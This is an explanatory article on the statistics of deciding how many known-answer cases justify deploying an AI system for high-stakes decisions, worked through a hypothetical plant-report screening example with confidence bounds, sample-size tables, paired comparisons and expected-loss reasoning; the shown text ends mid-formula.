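# How many known-answer cases are needed before trusting an AI system with high-stakes judgments

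## What can a test on cases with known answers show?

Before letting an AI system make high-stakes judgments, an organisation often tests it on a small set of cases with known answers. Suppose staff at an industrial plant write a report whenever something goes wrong, and an AI system reads each report and decides whether the plant must stop. The managers will accept wrong decisions on at most 5% of reports, counting needless and missed stops equally. Engineers test the system on 20 old reports for which a thorough investigation has settled the right decision, and it gets all 20 right. What would the managers be justified in doing, given that result?

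The plant is hypothetical, but related systems exist. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, offers software for screening reports at nuclear plants. According to INL's *MIRACLE*, a machine-learning model gives a confidence score for whether a report describes a "condition adverse to quality", the industry's term for a problem that the plant must find and correct promptly. A typical US nuclear plant may receive 10,000 or more new reports a year, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor* from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The reports range from cracked sidewalks to conditions that could make operation unsafe. With 10,000 reports a year, a 5% error rate would mean about 500 wrong decisions.

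A *known-answer case* is one whose right answer people have established independently of the system being tested. The *known-answer set* is the collection of these cases used to decide whether to deploy the system, and the *answer key* is the record of their right answers. *Target cases* are those the system will judge after deployment, before anyone knows the answers. The *bar* is the highest error rate at which the organisation is willing to deploy the system, here 5%.

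Three fields have worked on this problem. In the study of expert judgment, researchers score experts on *seed questions*, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn, before using the same experts' answers to questions that data cannot settle. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes this method. In medicine, developers compare a new diagnostic test with a reference standard, which the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. In AI evaluation, developers and outside testers run models on fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks, and use the scores to compare models or to decide whether to release one.

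### The observed and the true error rate

The system's *observed error rate* is 0 out of 20, or 0%. Management needs the *true error rate*, the share of all reports of this kind that the system would get wrong. The test only estimates this rate, and as the FDA points out for diagnostic tests, another subset of patients would probably have given a different estimate.

AI evaluators have begun to make the same distinction. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separate *benchmark accuracy*, performance on one fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population"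 and aims to estimate the average score over that population. Chance also enters through the answers, because many AI systems can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The true error rate averages over that variation too.

A system can get a perfect score on a test of 20 reports even if its true error rate is twice what the bar allows. Suppose that true rate is 10%. The system gets any one report right with probability 0.9, two in a row with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and 20 in a row with probability 0.9²⁰, which is about 0.12. It would therefore get a perfect score on about one test in eight.

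Organisations sometimes decide on the basis of far fewer than 20 cases. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), a study of document work in financial firms, describes the usual demonstration to a steering committee as one correct run on one case. A system that is wrong on 10% of cases would pass such a demonstration nine times out of ten.

### Two ways to decide wrongly

Any rule that turns a test result into a decision can fail in two ways. A *false licence* is the approval of a system whose true error rate is above the bar. A *false refusal* is the rejection of a system whose true error rate is below it. If the plant approves a system only when it answers all 20 reports correctly, the chance of a mistake depends on how good the system really is:

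| True error rate | Chance of 20 correct out of 20 | Possible mistake | Chance of that mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | false refusal | 18% |
| 2% | 67% | false refusal | 33% |
| 4% | 44% | false refusal | 56% |
| 6% | 29% | false licence | 29% |
| 10% | 12% | false licence | 12% |
| 14% | 5% | false licence | 5% |
| 20% | 1% | false licence | 1% |

A test on twenty reports is fairly good at catching a very bad system, but it is unreliable for systems near the bar. The rule rejects more than half of the systems that are wrong on 4% of reports and passes more than a quarter of those that are wrong on 6%.

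Other authors use other names for these mistakes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses "false certification" for the case where a model that sometimes produces harmful output produces none during the test. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the checks that a developer runs before releasing a model. Its "miss rate" is the chance that an unacceptable candidate passes a given test, and its "false-alarm rate" is the chance that an acceptable one fails. In that paper, a miss corresponds to what statisticians call a Type II error and a false alarm to a Type I error. These numbers are easy to confuse because they depend on the starting presumption. For a tester who presumes that a system is unfit until the evidence shows otherwise, the false licence is the Type I error.

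*Power* is the probability that a test approves a system that is better than the required standard by a stated margin. The definition needs a margin because no test of practical size can reliably tell a system that is wrong on 4.9% of reports from one that is wrong on 5.1%. If the plant wants to approve systems that are wrong on only 2% of reports, its rule of 20 correct out of 20 has a power of 67%. Allowing one error would raise the power to 94%, but it would also raise the chance of passing a system that is wrong on 10% of reports from 12% to 39%. With only 20 cases, changing the pass mark makes one of these mistakes less likely and the other more likely, whereas a larger test can reduce both.

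The chance that a system with a perfect score is a bad one depends on which systems are tested, so it can differ from the 12%. Suppose there are 100 candidates, 50 of them wrong on 2% of reports and 50 wrong on 10%. About 33 of the good ones and 6 of the bad ones would get all 20 reports right, so roughly 15% of the approved systems would be bad. With the same test and pass mark but only 10 good systems among the 100, about 7 good ones and 11 bad ones would pass, so most of the approved systems would be bad.

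A plant that approves an AI system may not find out for a long time whether the system meets its 5% error limit. Researchers with more known-answer cases can check how often the approval rule lets through a system that doesn't. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) does this for a medical AI agent, requiring 95% accuracy, which is equivalent to the plant's limit. The study splits its cases in two in many different ways. Each time, it uses one part to decide whether to deploy the agent, then counts how often an approved agent falls below 95% accuracy on the cases it accepts in the other part.

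### The upper confidence bound

An *upper confidence bound* is a limit on the true error rate, calculated from a test result. The 95% bound is the highest true error rate at which a system would have at least a 5% chance of matching or beating the observed score. For a score of 20 out of 20, the bound is 13.9%, because a system with that error rate has a 5% chance of a perfect score. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets out the same calculation for small trials of new treatments in which no patient suffers the feared adverse event.

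The 20 correct answers therefore support the claim that the system is wrong on no more than about 14% of reports, but not the claim that it is wrong on no more than 5%. A management that wants 95% confidence in the 5% limit does not yet have grounds to deploy the system. It does have a reason to keep testing, since most very bad systems would have given a wrong answer by now. At 10,000 reports a year, a 5% error rate would mean 500 wrong decisions, and a rate of about 14% would mean nearly 1,400.

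The "95%" describes how the method performs over very many uses. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if people repeatedly calculate bounds this way, about 95% of the bounds will lie at or above the true error rate. Because errors come in whole numbers, the share is often somewhat higher. Any single bound either lies at or above the true rate or does not, so it is a mistake to say, after the test at the plant, that there is a 95% probability that the system's error rate is below 13.9%. That statement would need a further assumption about how common good and bad systems are, for the reason the 100 candidates showed.

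Training gives little protection against this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results, and found the misreading in many groups. In one of those studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% interval, all false according to the study's answer key. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference, although other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's method.

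The usual error bar also fails when a system gets a perfect score. The standard formula, which Miller recommends for tests with many questions, multiplies the share of correct answers by the share wrong, divides by the number of questions and takes the square root. If no answers are wrong, the error bar is zero, which would wrongly imply that a perfect score on 20 reports leaves no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that formulas of this type suit benchmarks with thousands of questions and fail on small, specialised ones. A much older paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gives surgeons a similar warning. It urges them not to call a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong so far, and to look at the upper limit on the risk instead, citing the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong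 is everything alright?"

### Five assumptions behind the numbers

The 12%, the 13.9% and every entry in the table hold only under certain conditions. Real tests often break one or more of them.

1. The known-answer cases are a random draw from the target cases. If the tester draws them from somewhere else, for example from an archive that leaves out the doubtful reports, the test measures the error rate on a different kind of case.

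2. The cases are independent, so that for a system with a given true error rate, success on one says nothing about success on another. If five of the 20 reports concern the same leaking valve, the system may get all five right or all five wrong together, and the test carries less information than its 20 cases suggest.

3. The answer key is correct. A wrong key can mark a system down for being right and reward one that shares the mistake, which is what happened in the study by Ahuja, where two models lost marks on a wrongly keyed case and a third looked perfect.

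4. The tester chooses one system in advance and deploys that same system. If the tester tries many versions on the same 20 reports and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, which will not carry over to new reports.

5. The tester fixes the number of cases in advance. A tester who can stop at any moment when the tally looks good gives a bad system many chances to pass where the calculation allows for one.

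Fields that test judgment share these conditions. FDA asks for patients from the population that the diagnostic test will serve, assumes one sample per patient, warns about errors in the reference standard, and recommends testing the final version of the device. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which develops a procedure for certifying that an AI system is safe to release, assumes that inputs are independent and come from a single fixed distribution of the cases the system will meet. Kaur adds a requirement especially relevant to the first condition, that success extend beyond the specific items in the test, because a system can learn to pass them. A model whose training data included the 20 old reports may recall their outcomes, which it cannot do for a new report.

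Testing more cases reduces the uncertainty from random sampling, but the FDA states that increasing the number of subjects does nothing to reduce bias, meaning an error that systematically pushes the estimate up or down. Suppose the plant's archive contains only clear-cut reports and the system answers 1,000 of them without a mistake. The upper confidence bound on its error rate falls to 0.3% for clear-cut reports, but its error rate on doubtful ones remains unknown.

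## How many cases show that one system meets a fixed bar?

The plant's 20 correct answers left an upper confidence bound of 13.9%, far above the 5% bar. To find out how many reports they need, the engineers can use the same calculation but set the bound to 5%, the error rate they want to rule out, and solve for the number of reports.

### The zero-error rule

Suppose the engineers will approve the system only if it makes no errors at all. A system with true error rate p gets n independent reports in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want a system exactly at the bar to have at most a 5% chance of passing, since any worse system would then have a smaller chance still. Writing α for that 5%, they need

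(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a 5% bar, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(0.95) is −0.0513. The result is 58.4, so the plant needs 59 reports without an error.

| Bar | Cases needed with no errors, 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |

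The last column uses a shortcut. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Likewise, after n cases without an error, the upper confidence bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It is slightly too cautious, giving 15% for the plant's 20 reports instead of 13.9%. Drug safety monitors use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for that purpose. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the bar, so a bar of 0.01% would take about 30,000.

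The full formula also works at other confidence levels. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* applies it to cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. Researchers testing an add-on treatment to protect hearing might want 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%. Because that rate is so high, the formula gives only 6.2, which means seven patients are enough if none of them loses hearing.

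### What a longer test buys

The 59-report test protects the plant from bad systems, but it also often rejects good ones. A system that is wrong on only 1% of reports gets 59 in a row right with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%. The plant would reject it almost half the time, usually over a single error.

A longer test can allow for some errors. If the plant permits up to c errors, the engineers add up the binomial probabilities of making 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c errors, and look for the smallest n at which a system at the bar passes no more than 5% of the time:

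Σ (k = 0 to c) C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ α

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n reports the system gets wrong. The plans for the 5% bar are as follows.

| Errors allowed | Reports needed | Power if the true error rate is 1% | Power if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 63% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 70% |

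Under all five plans, a system exactly at the bar passes just under 5% of the time. The extra reports mainly increase power, the chance that a system better than the bar passes. How many reports the plant needs depends on how good it expects the candidates to be. To approve a system with a 2% error rate about four times in five, it would need 234 reports and would have to allow up to six errors.

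US blood banks use almost the same plans. FDA's *Pre-Storage Leukocyte Reduction of Whole Blood and Blood Components Intended for Transfusion* (2012) covers filtering white cells out of donated blood. It calls for 95% confidence that more than 95% of units meet the standard. A sample passes with no failures in 60 units, at most one in 94, or at most two in 124. The first two samples are one unit larger than the minimum needed for that confidence.

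The guidance also describes a two-stage plan. A blood bank tests 60 units and passes if none fails. If exactly one fails, it may test another 71 and passes if none of those fails. By the binomial formula, a process with a 1% failure rate passes this plan 71% of the time and needs the second stage only about a third of the time. Testing only 34 more units in the second stage, for the same total of 94 as the one-failure plan, would not be enough. Because the process has already had one chance to pass at 60, one at the 5% limit would pass about 7% of the time. For a similar reason, FDA does not let a blood bank that planned to test 94 units stop at 60, even if none has failed.

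The same numbers are used in nuclear safety. Engineers run a computer model of a reactor many times with randomly varied inputs to find a value that at least 95% of possible results would stay below. The chance that 59 runs all fall within that lower 95% is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%, so engineers can be 95% confident that the highest of the 59 results is such a value. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the method on a bell curve whose true value they knew. The highest of 59 results overshot it by 41%, while the fourth-highest of 153 overshot it by 21%. They recommended 153 runs for future analyses at Idaho National Laboratory. A short test exaggerates the safety margin in this case, much as it leads to the rejection of good systems at the plant.

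### Separate counts for misses and false alarms

A single error rate counts missed stops and needless stops together, so a dangerous system can still have a low error rate. Suppose 3% of reports call for a stop. A system that answered "keep running" to every report would miss all of them, yet its error rate would be 3%, which is within the bar. It would pass the 59-report test about one time in six.

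If the managers also want to know that the system misses no more than 5% of the necessary stops, they have to count those reports separately. The zero-error rule still applies, but n is now the number of reports that call for a stop. If such reports make up 5% of the total, a random sample of 59 will contain about three. If the system gets all three right, the upper bound on its miss rate is 63%. The plant needs 59 reports that call for a stop, and would have to sample an average of about 59 / 0.05 = 1,180 reports at random to collect them. Nearly half of samples that size would contain fewer than 59 stops. A sample of roughly 1,450 would contain enough 95% of the time.

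Medical researchers plan their studies in the same way. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. *What is the significance of a new breast mass*, a study of women referred to a clinic, needed 73 women with cancer to estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within five percentage points. About 20% of the women referred had cancer, so the researchers planned for 365 participants. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence*, a study in Mozambique, describes the full procedure, which is to calculate the number of participants needed for sensitivity and the number needed for specificity, then use the larger.

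When the condition is rare, estimating sensitivity almost always determines how many participants are needed. For a disease that affects 5% of participants, *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* gives a total of 8,040 people to estimate a sensitivity of about 50% with an interval ten points wide. Estimating a specificity between 70% and 95% with an interval of the same width takes at most 359 people.

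If the plant's archive already records which reports called for a stop, the plant can avoid reading 1,180 reports. It could draw 59 at random from those that did and 59 from the rest, for a total of 118. Reports that called for a stop would make up half of this set but only 5% of the real flow, so the engineers would need to weight the two groups' error rates by their real shares to get the overall error rate. A system that misses 4% of stops and raises false alarms on 1% of other reports would be wrong on 2.5% of this set, but on only about 1.2% of reports in use (0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1%).

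Requiring the system to pass both tests does not raise the risk of a false licence, because a system that is bad on one kind of report still has to pass the test for that kind. But it lowers the power. A system that is wrong on 1% of each kind of report passes both 59-report tests only 31% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). If each test instead allows two errors in 124 reports, the same system passes both 76% of the time.

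### Intervals for a system that makes some errors

The plans above give only a pass or a fail. The engineers will often also want to report a range for the true error rate, but the usual formula gives a poor one in small tests. If the system makes one error in 20 cases, the formula's 95% interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, even though an error rate cannot be negative. Bowyer and colleagues show similar failures on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, where some intervals extend past the possible range and others have zero width.

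The formula fails because it treats the possible scores as a symmetrical bell curve and estimates its width from the score itself. For a system that is rarely wrong, the real distribution is lopsided, with no errors in many tests and several in a few. A lucky score also makes the estimated width too small, so the interval is narrowest when the score most overstates the system's accuracy.

Statisticians have better methods for small sets, and three are easy to use.

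- The *Clopper-Pearson* or exact interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. The 13.9% bound for 20 correct answers is of this kind.
- The *Wilson* interval keeps the bell curve but calculates its width separately for each possible true error rate, and so it does not collapse when the observed rate is zero. After n cases with no errors, the 95% upper bound is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.645.
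- The *Bayesian beta-binomial* interval starts from an assumption about how likely each error rate was before the test, often that all rates from 0% to 100% were equally likely. After e errors in n cases, the updated probabilities follow a curve called the Beta(1 + e, 1 + n − e) distribution, and the upper bound is the point with 95% of the probability below it.

This table compares the one-sided 95% upper bounds.

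| Test result | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 errors in 20 | 0% | 11.9% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 error in 20 | 13.0% | 19.6% | 20.7% | 21.6% |
| 0 errors in 59 | 0% | 4.4% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

Only the Bayesian method gives a probability that the error rate is below a given level. For 20 correct out of 20, it gives a 66% probability that the error rate is below 5%. That figure depends on the starting assumption that the system was as likely to be wrong on 80% of reports as on 2%.

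Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals contain the truth. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each length of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and repeated the experiment five times. Even with 100 questions, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test's results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every length, and the Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

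The Bayesian method had an advantage in this experiment because the true accuracies came from the same even spread that the method assumes. In further simulations, with models that were mostly good or mostly bad, it generally still did no worse than the usual formula. The even spread also favored the usual formula, which does worst when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, and a system fit for high-stakes work should be near 100%. With a true error rate of 2% and a test of 100 cases, the formula's interval contains the true rate only 87% of the time, based on binomial probabilities. Nearly all of the failures are tests with no errors, where the interval has no width.

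Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper-Pearson, which is reasonable for reporting a benchmark score but less so for approving a system. Wilson intervals contain the true error rate about 95% of the time on average across many possible rates, but can do so less often at a particular rate. With the Wilson bound, the plant could approve a system after 52 reports without an error, and a system wrong on 5% of reports would pass that test 6.9% of the time. Clopper-Pearson keeps the risk of wrongly approving a system at or below 5% whatever the true error rate is, though the plant would need seven more reports.

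The choice of method can change a decision even in a fairly large test. Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a guide for developers, gives an example with the same 5% bar. With the usual formula, a 3% defect rate in 200 samples gives an interval from 0.6% to 5.4%, so the product does not pass. The same rate in 400 samples gives an upper limit of 4.7%, so the product passes. But the Clopper-Pearson interval for 12 defects in 400 has an upper limit of 5.2%, so by that method the product would not pass. Both intervals are two-sided, with a 2.5% risk at each end. A one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound puts the whole 5% at the upper end and gives a limit of 4.8%, so the product would pass. The plant should therefore choose a method before it sees the score.

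### Test sets of 10 to 50 cases

Many developers of AI systems use smaller sets than any of these plans require. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes sets of 10 to 50 cases as a common recommendation. No set of that size can show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate meets a 5% bar. A perfect score leaves an upper bound on the error rate of 26% with 10 cases and 5.8% with 50.

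The guides that Zhou and colleagues cite for this practice recommend different sample sizes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* comes closest to their description, with the advice that "20-50 simple tasks drawn from real failures is a great start". Yan recommends more than 200 samples, including 50 to 100 failures. Zhou and colleagues also cite an early 2026 guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach developers how to test AI products. In their newer *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend reading at least 100 records of user sessions to find out how a product fails. If a language model will then do the grading, they recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure.

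They set aside some of those examples for a final test of the grader, if possible 30 to 50 good outputs and 30 to 50 bad ones. This counts good and bad outputs separately, but the numbers are still small for a strict bar. A grader that catches all 30 bad outputs in the test could still miss up to 9.5% of bad outputs in general, and one that catches all 50 could miss up to 5.8%.

Anthropic recommends its small sets for the early development of an agent, when each change tends to have a large effect, and says that mature agents may need larger ones. This is sound advice for development, because developers can use tasks taken from past failures to check whether they have fixed those failures and whether any have come back. But these tasks are not a random sample of the agent's future work, so a perfect score on 50 of them does not support even the 5.8% bound for that work. An organisation that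 already has such a set would still need a new, random one to decide whether to deploy the agent.

A small set can reveal a large improvement. Suppose a change to an agent fixes eight of 20 tasks and breaks none. If the change made no real difference and each of those eight results was equally likely to be a fix or a break, the chance of all eight going the same way would be 1 in 128.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

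The same reasoning works for comparing two systems. Suppose the plant tests systems A and B on the same 100 reports.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 88 | 7 |
| **A wrong** | 1 | 4 |

A made 5 errors and B made 11. Both were right on 88 reports and both were wrong on 4, so only the 8 reports on which they differed help show which system is better. A was right on 7 of these and B on 1. The *McNemar test* gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two systems were equally good, with each of the 8 reports like the toss of a fair coin. Eight tosses have 256 possible outcomes, of which 9 have at least 7 heads and 9 have at least 7 tails. The probability, or *p-value*, is therefore 18/256, or 0.070. By the common convention that a p-value must be below 0.05, the plant could not yet conclude that A is better.

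*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) includes the same seven-to-one split, from a study of 21 children whose airways were tested before and after a transplant. The exact p-value is also 0.070, even though the plant has almost five times as many cases, because the test ignores the cases that agree. Fagerland and colleagues argue that this exact version is too cautious. When they calculated its false alarm rate for equally good alternatives and a 5% limit, it was barely more than 3% even with 100 pairs. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and so lowers the p-value to 0.039. The mid-p test is not guaranteed to stay within the 5% limit, but it did so in all 9,595 situations they examined.

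The plant would conclude that A is better with the mid-p version but not with the exact version. As with the intervals, the engineers should choose the version before they see the results. With either version, it helps to test both systems on the same reports. If A had made 5 errors on one set of 100 reports and B had made 11 on another set of 100, the usual test for two separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.12.

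Good systems rarely differ on a case, so comparing them takes many cases. Suppose A is wrong on 2% of reports and B on 5%, and both are wrong on the same 1%. They differ on only 5% of reports, or one report in a test of 20. Under the standard sample-size formula for a McNemar test, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 430 reports. A system can also win such a comparison without being good enough to deploy. A's 5 errors in 100 reports give an upper confidence bound of 10.2%, twice the plant's bar.

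## How should the stakes set the bar and the number of cases?

The plant needs 59 reports without an error because its managers chose a 5% bar and the calculation uses 95% confidence, which is only a convention. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, points out that medical researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive and a 10% to 20% risk of a false negative. The theory of testing gives no reason for those figures and does not account for how much harm each mistake does. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) calls a one-sided limit of 2.5% conventional, but also describes success criteria that minimise expected loss.

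It is better to work with the error rate itself than with a required level of certainty that a system meets the bar, because harm rises with the error rate. A system that is wrong on 5.1% of reports is hardly worse than one that is wrong on 4.9%, while one that is wrong on 20% is far worse. A demand for 95% certainty ignores these differences. If every false licence did one fixed amount of harm and every false refusal another, approving a system with a 95% probability of meeting the bar would break even when a false licence was 19 times as harmful as a false refusal, because 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1.

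### Comparing expected losses

Suppose the plant's human reviewers are wrong on 8% of reports, and an error is equally bad whoever makes it. The plant should deploy the system if its *expected error rate*, the average of its possible error rates weighted by their probabilities, is below 8%. If the engineers start from the same even spread of possible rates as in the Bayesian interval, the expected rate after e errors in n cases is (e + 1)/(n + 2). With no errors, it is 8.3% after 10 cases and 7.7% after 11, so 11 cases are enough. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 8%, the plant would need 36 cases without an error.

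If an error by the system does five times as much harm as a human one, perhaps because nobody rechecks its decisions, its expected error rate has to be below the human rate of 8% divided by 5, which is 1.6%. In general, the bar is the human error rate divided by the ratio of the harm from a system error to the harm from a human one.

| Cost of a system error, relative to a human one | Bar | Cases to bring the expected error rate below the bar | Cases for 95% confidence |
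|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 11 | 36 |
| 1.6 | 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 61 | 186 |

All these counts are for tests with no errors. The middle row is the managers' original bar, which makes sense if a system error is 1.6 times as bad as a human one. The first test, with 20 correct answers, was enough to deploy under that bar because it brought the expected error rate down to 4.5%.

A system that is wrong on exactly 8% of reports would pass the 11-case test 40% of the time, but it would do no more harm than the people it replaced. Manski recommends judging a decision rule by its *regret*, the average loss compared with always making the better choice. Regret is the chance of approving a bad system multiplied by the extra errors it would make, or the chance of refusing a good system multiplied by the errors it would have prevented. The next table shows the largest regret of each kind, in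 extra wrong decisions per 10,000 reports, when all errors are equally harmful.

| Test | Worst regret from false licences | Worst regret from false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cases, no errors allowed | 118 | 146 |
| 36 cases, no errors allowed | 5 | 333 |
| 36 cases, up to two errors allowed | 71 | 81 |

The conventional 36-case test almost eliminates the harm from bad systems, but it rejects so many good ones that its worst case is more than twice as bad as the 11-case test's. The plant would do better to allow two errors in 36 cases, which is also the limit the expected-loss rule gives.

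Manski applied this reasoning to a trial that compared removing lymph nodes with observing them in melanoma patients. The investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-point difference in survival, which amounts to an acceptable regret of 0.85 points. Manski and a colleague calculated that 488 patients would have kept regret that low, but the trial enrolled 1,939.

A missed stop can also cause a different loss from a needless one. In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) derive the relative weight of the two errors from the level of risk at which a doctor would start treatment. If the managers would stop the plant whenever the chance of danger exceeded 10%, they treat one missed stop as equal to nine needless ones. Suppose 5% of reports call for a stop. A system that misses 20% of stops and raises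 false alarms on 1% of other reports has an error rate of about 2%, and its loss per 100 reports equals about 10 needless stops. A system that misses 2% of stops and raises false alarms on 6% of other reports has a higher error rate, 5.8%, but a lower loss, equal to 6.6 needless stops.

### Whose prior should count?

The figure of 11 cases depends on the starting assumption, or *prior*. One simple kind of prior works like a record of imaginary earlier cases. If that record contains *a* errors and *b* correct answers, the expected error rate after *n* further correct answers is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The even spread is equivalent to a record of one error and one correct answer.

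| Prior | Cases needed for an 8% bar | Cases needed for a 1.6% bar |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 11 | 61 |
| Sceptical, worth 2 errors in 10 cases | 16 | 116 |
| Even spread plus the developer's 100 error-free tests, at one-fifth weight | 0 | 41 |
| The same tests at full weight | 0 | 0 |

The sceptical prior requires more cases than the even spread, even though its initial expected error rate is lower (20% rather than 50%). It assigns little probability to very low error rates, so the system needs a longer run of correct answers to make them believable.

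The argument for counting a developer's evidence is that ignoring it wastes information and delays good systems. FDA cites Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection approved in 2022, whose final trial formally included data from an earlier trial in its main analysis. The argument against is that the developer gains from approval and can choose which results to show. In a short test with few errors, the prior based on earlier evidence may also affect the conclusion more than the test data do. FDA therefore asks developers to justify the prior in advance, include unfavourable evidence and, often, give outside data less weight. Without such a discount, results from adults alone could meet the usual success criteria for a drug in children, whatever a trial in children found.

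Another approach is to use only the part of the prior that an assessor can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) developed such a method for self-driving cars. Suppose the plant's assessor can justify only an 80% chance that the system is wrong on at most 1% of reports. The method uses the least favourable prior that fits this claim, which is an 80% chance that the error rate is exactly 1% and a 20% chance that it is just above the 8% bar. With that prior, 22 cases without an error give a 95% probability that the system meets the bar. If the assessor can justify only a 50% chance, it takes 41 cases, more than the 36 needed with no prior.

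Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. They found that even assessors who try to be conservative can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if the records of past failures don't distinguish missed interventions from needless ones.

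A developer's confidence can also influence testing without influencing approval. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a scheme in which the developer uses its own prior to decide whether further trials are worth paying for, while the regulator approves the product on the trial results alone. This suits the plant, which could give documented tests reduced weight but should give no weight to developer confidence unsupported by tests.

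### When is another case worth its cost?

Eleven is the smallest number of cases that can justify deployment at the 8% bar, but it may not be the best length for a test. Sadatsafavi and colleagues separate the decision to adopt a system from the decision to do more research. The plant chooses whichever option has the lower expected loss today, then decides whether to do more research based on how much it could gain by finding out that this choice is wrong.

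The *expected value of sample information* is the average loss that a test of a given size would prevent by leading to better decisions. With the even spread and an 8% bar, the plant would keep its human reviewers if it ran no test, so a test has value only when its result leads the plant to deploy the system. Under this prior, a perfect score on 11 cases has a 1 in 12 chance of occurring, and the expected improvement would then be only 0.3 percentage points. Averaged over all possible test results, that is about three fewer wrong decisions per 10,000 reports.

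| Known-answer cases | Wrong decisions prevented per 10,000 reports, on average |
|---|---|
| 11 | 3 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 36 | 22 |
| 100 | 28 |
| 186 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 32 |

The last row is the *expected value of perfect information*, the most that any test can be worth. The gains from adding cases shrink quickly, as Sadatsafavi and colleagues found for a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They started with data on 500 patients and assumed that doctors would treat anyone whose predicted risk was above 2%. Across about 800,000 US heart attacks a year, perfect information would be worth 1,004 additional correctly identified high-risk patients. Studying 1,000 more patients would capture 806 of those, and going beyond 4,000 would add little. At treatment thresholds of 5% and 10%, further research had no value because the existing data were already enough to settle the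 choice.

### Why the best test grows with the square root

As a test gets longer, the range of plausible error rates narrows in proportion to 1/√n. This reduces the chance that a system is close enough to the bar to be misjudged, and it also reduces the harm of misjudging it. The loss that remains is the product of the two, so it falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. If N is the number of target cases, c the cost of each known-answer case and A a constant that depends on the bar and the prior, the total loss is about

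N × A/n + c × n

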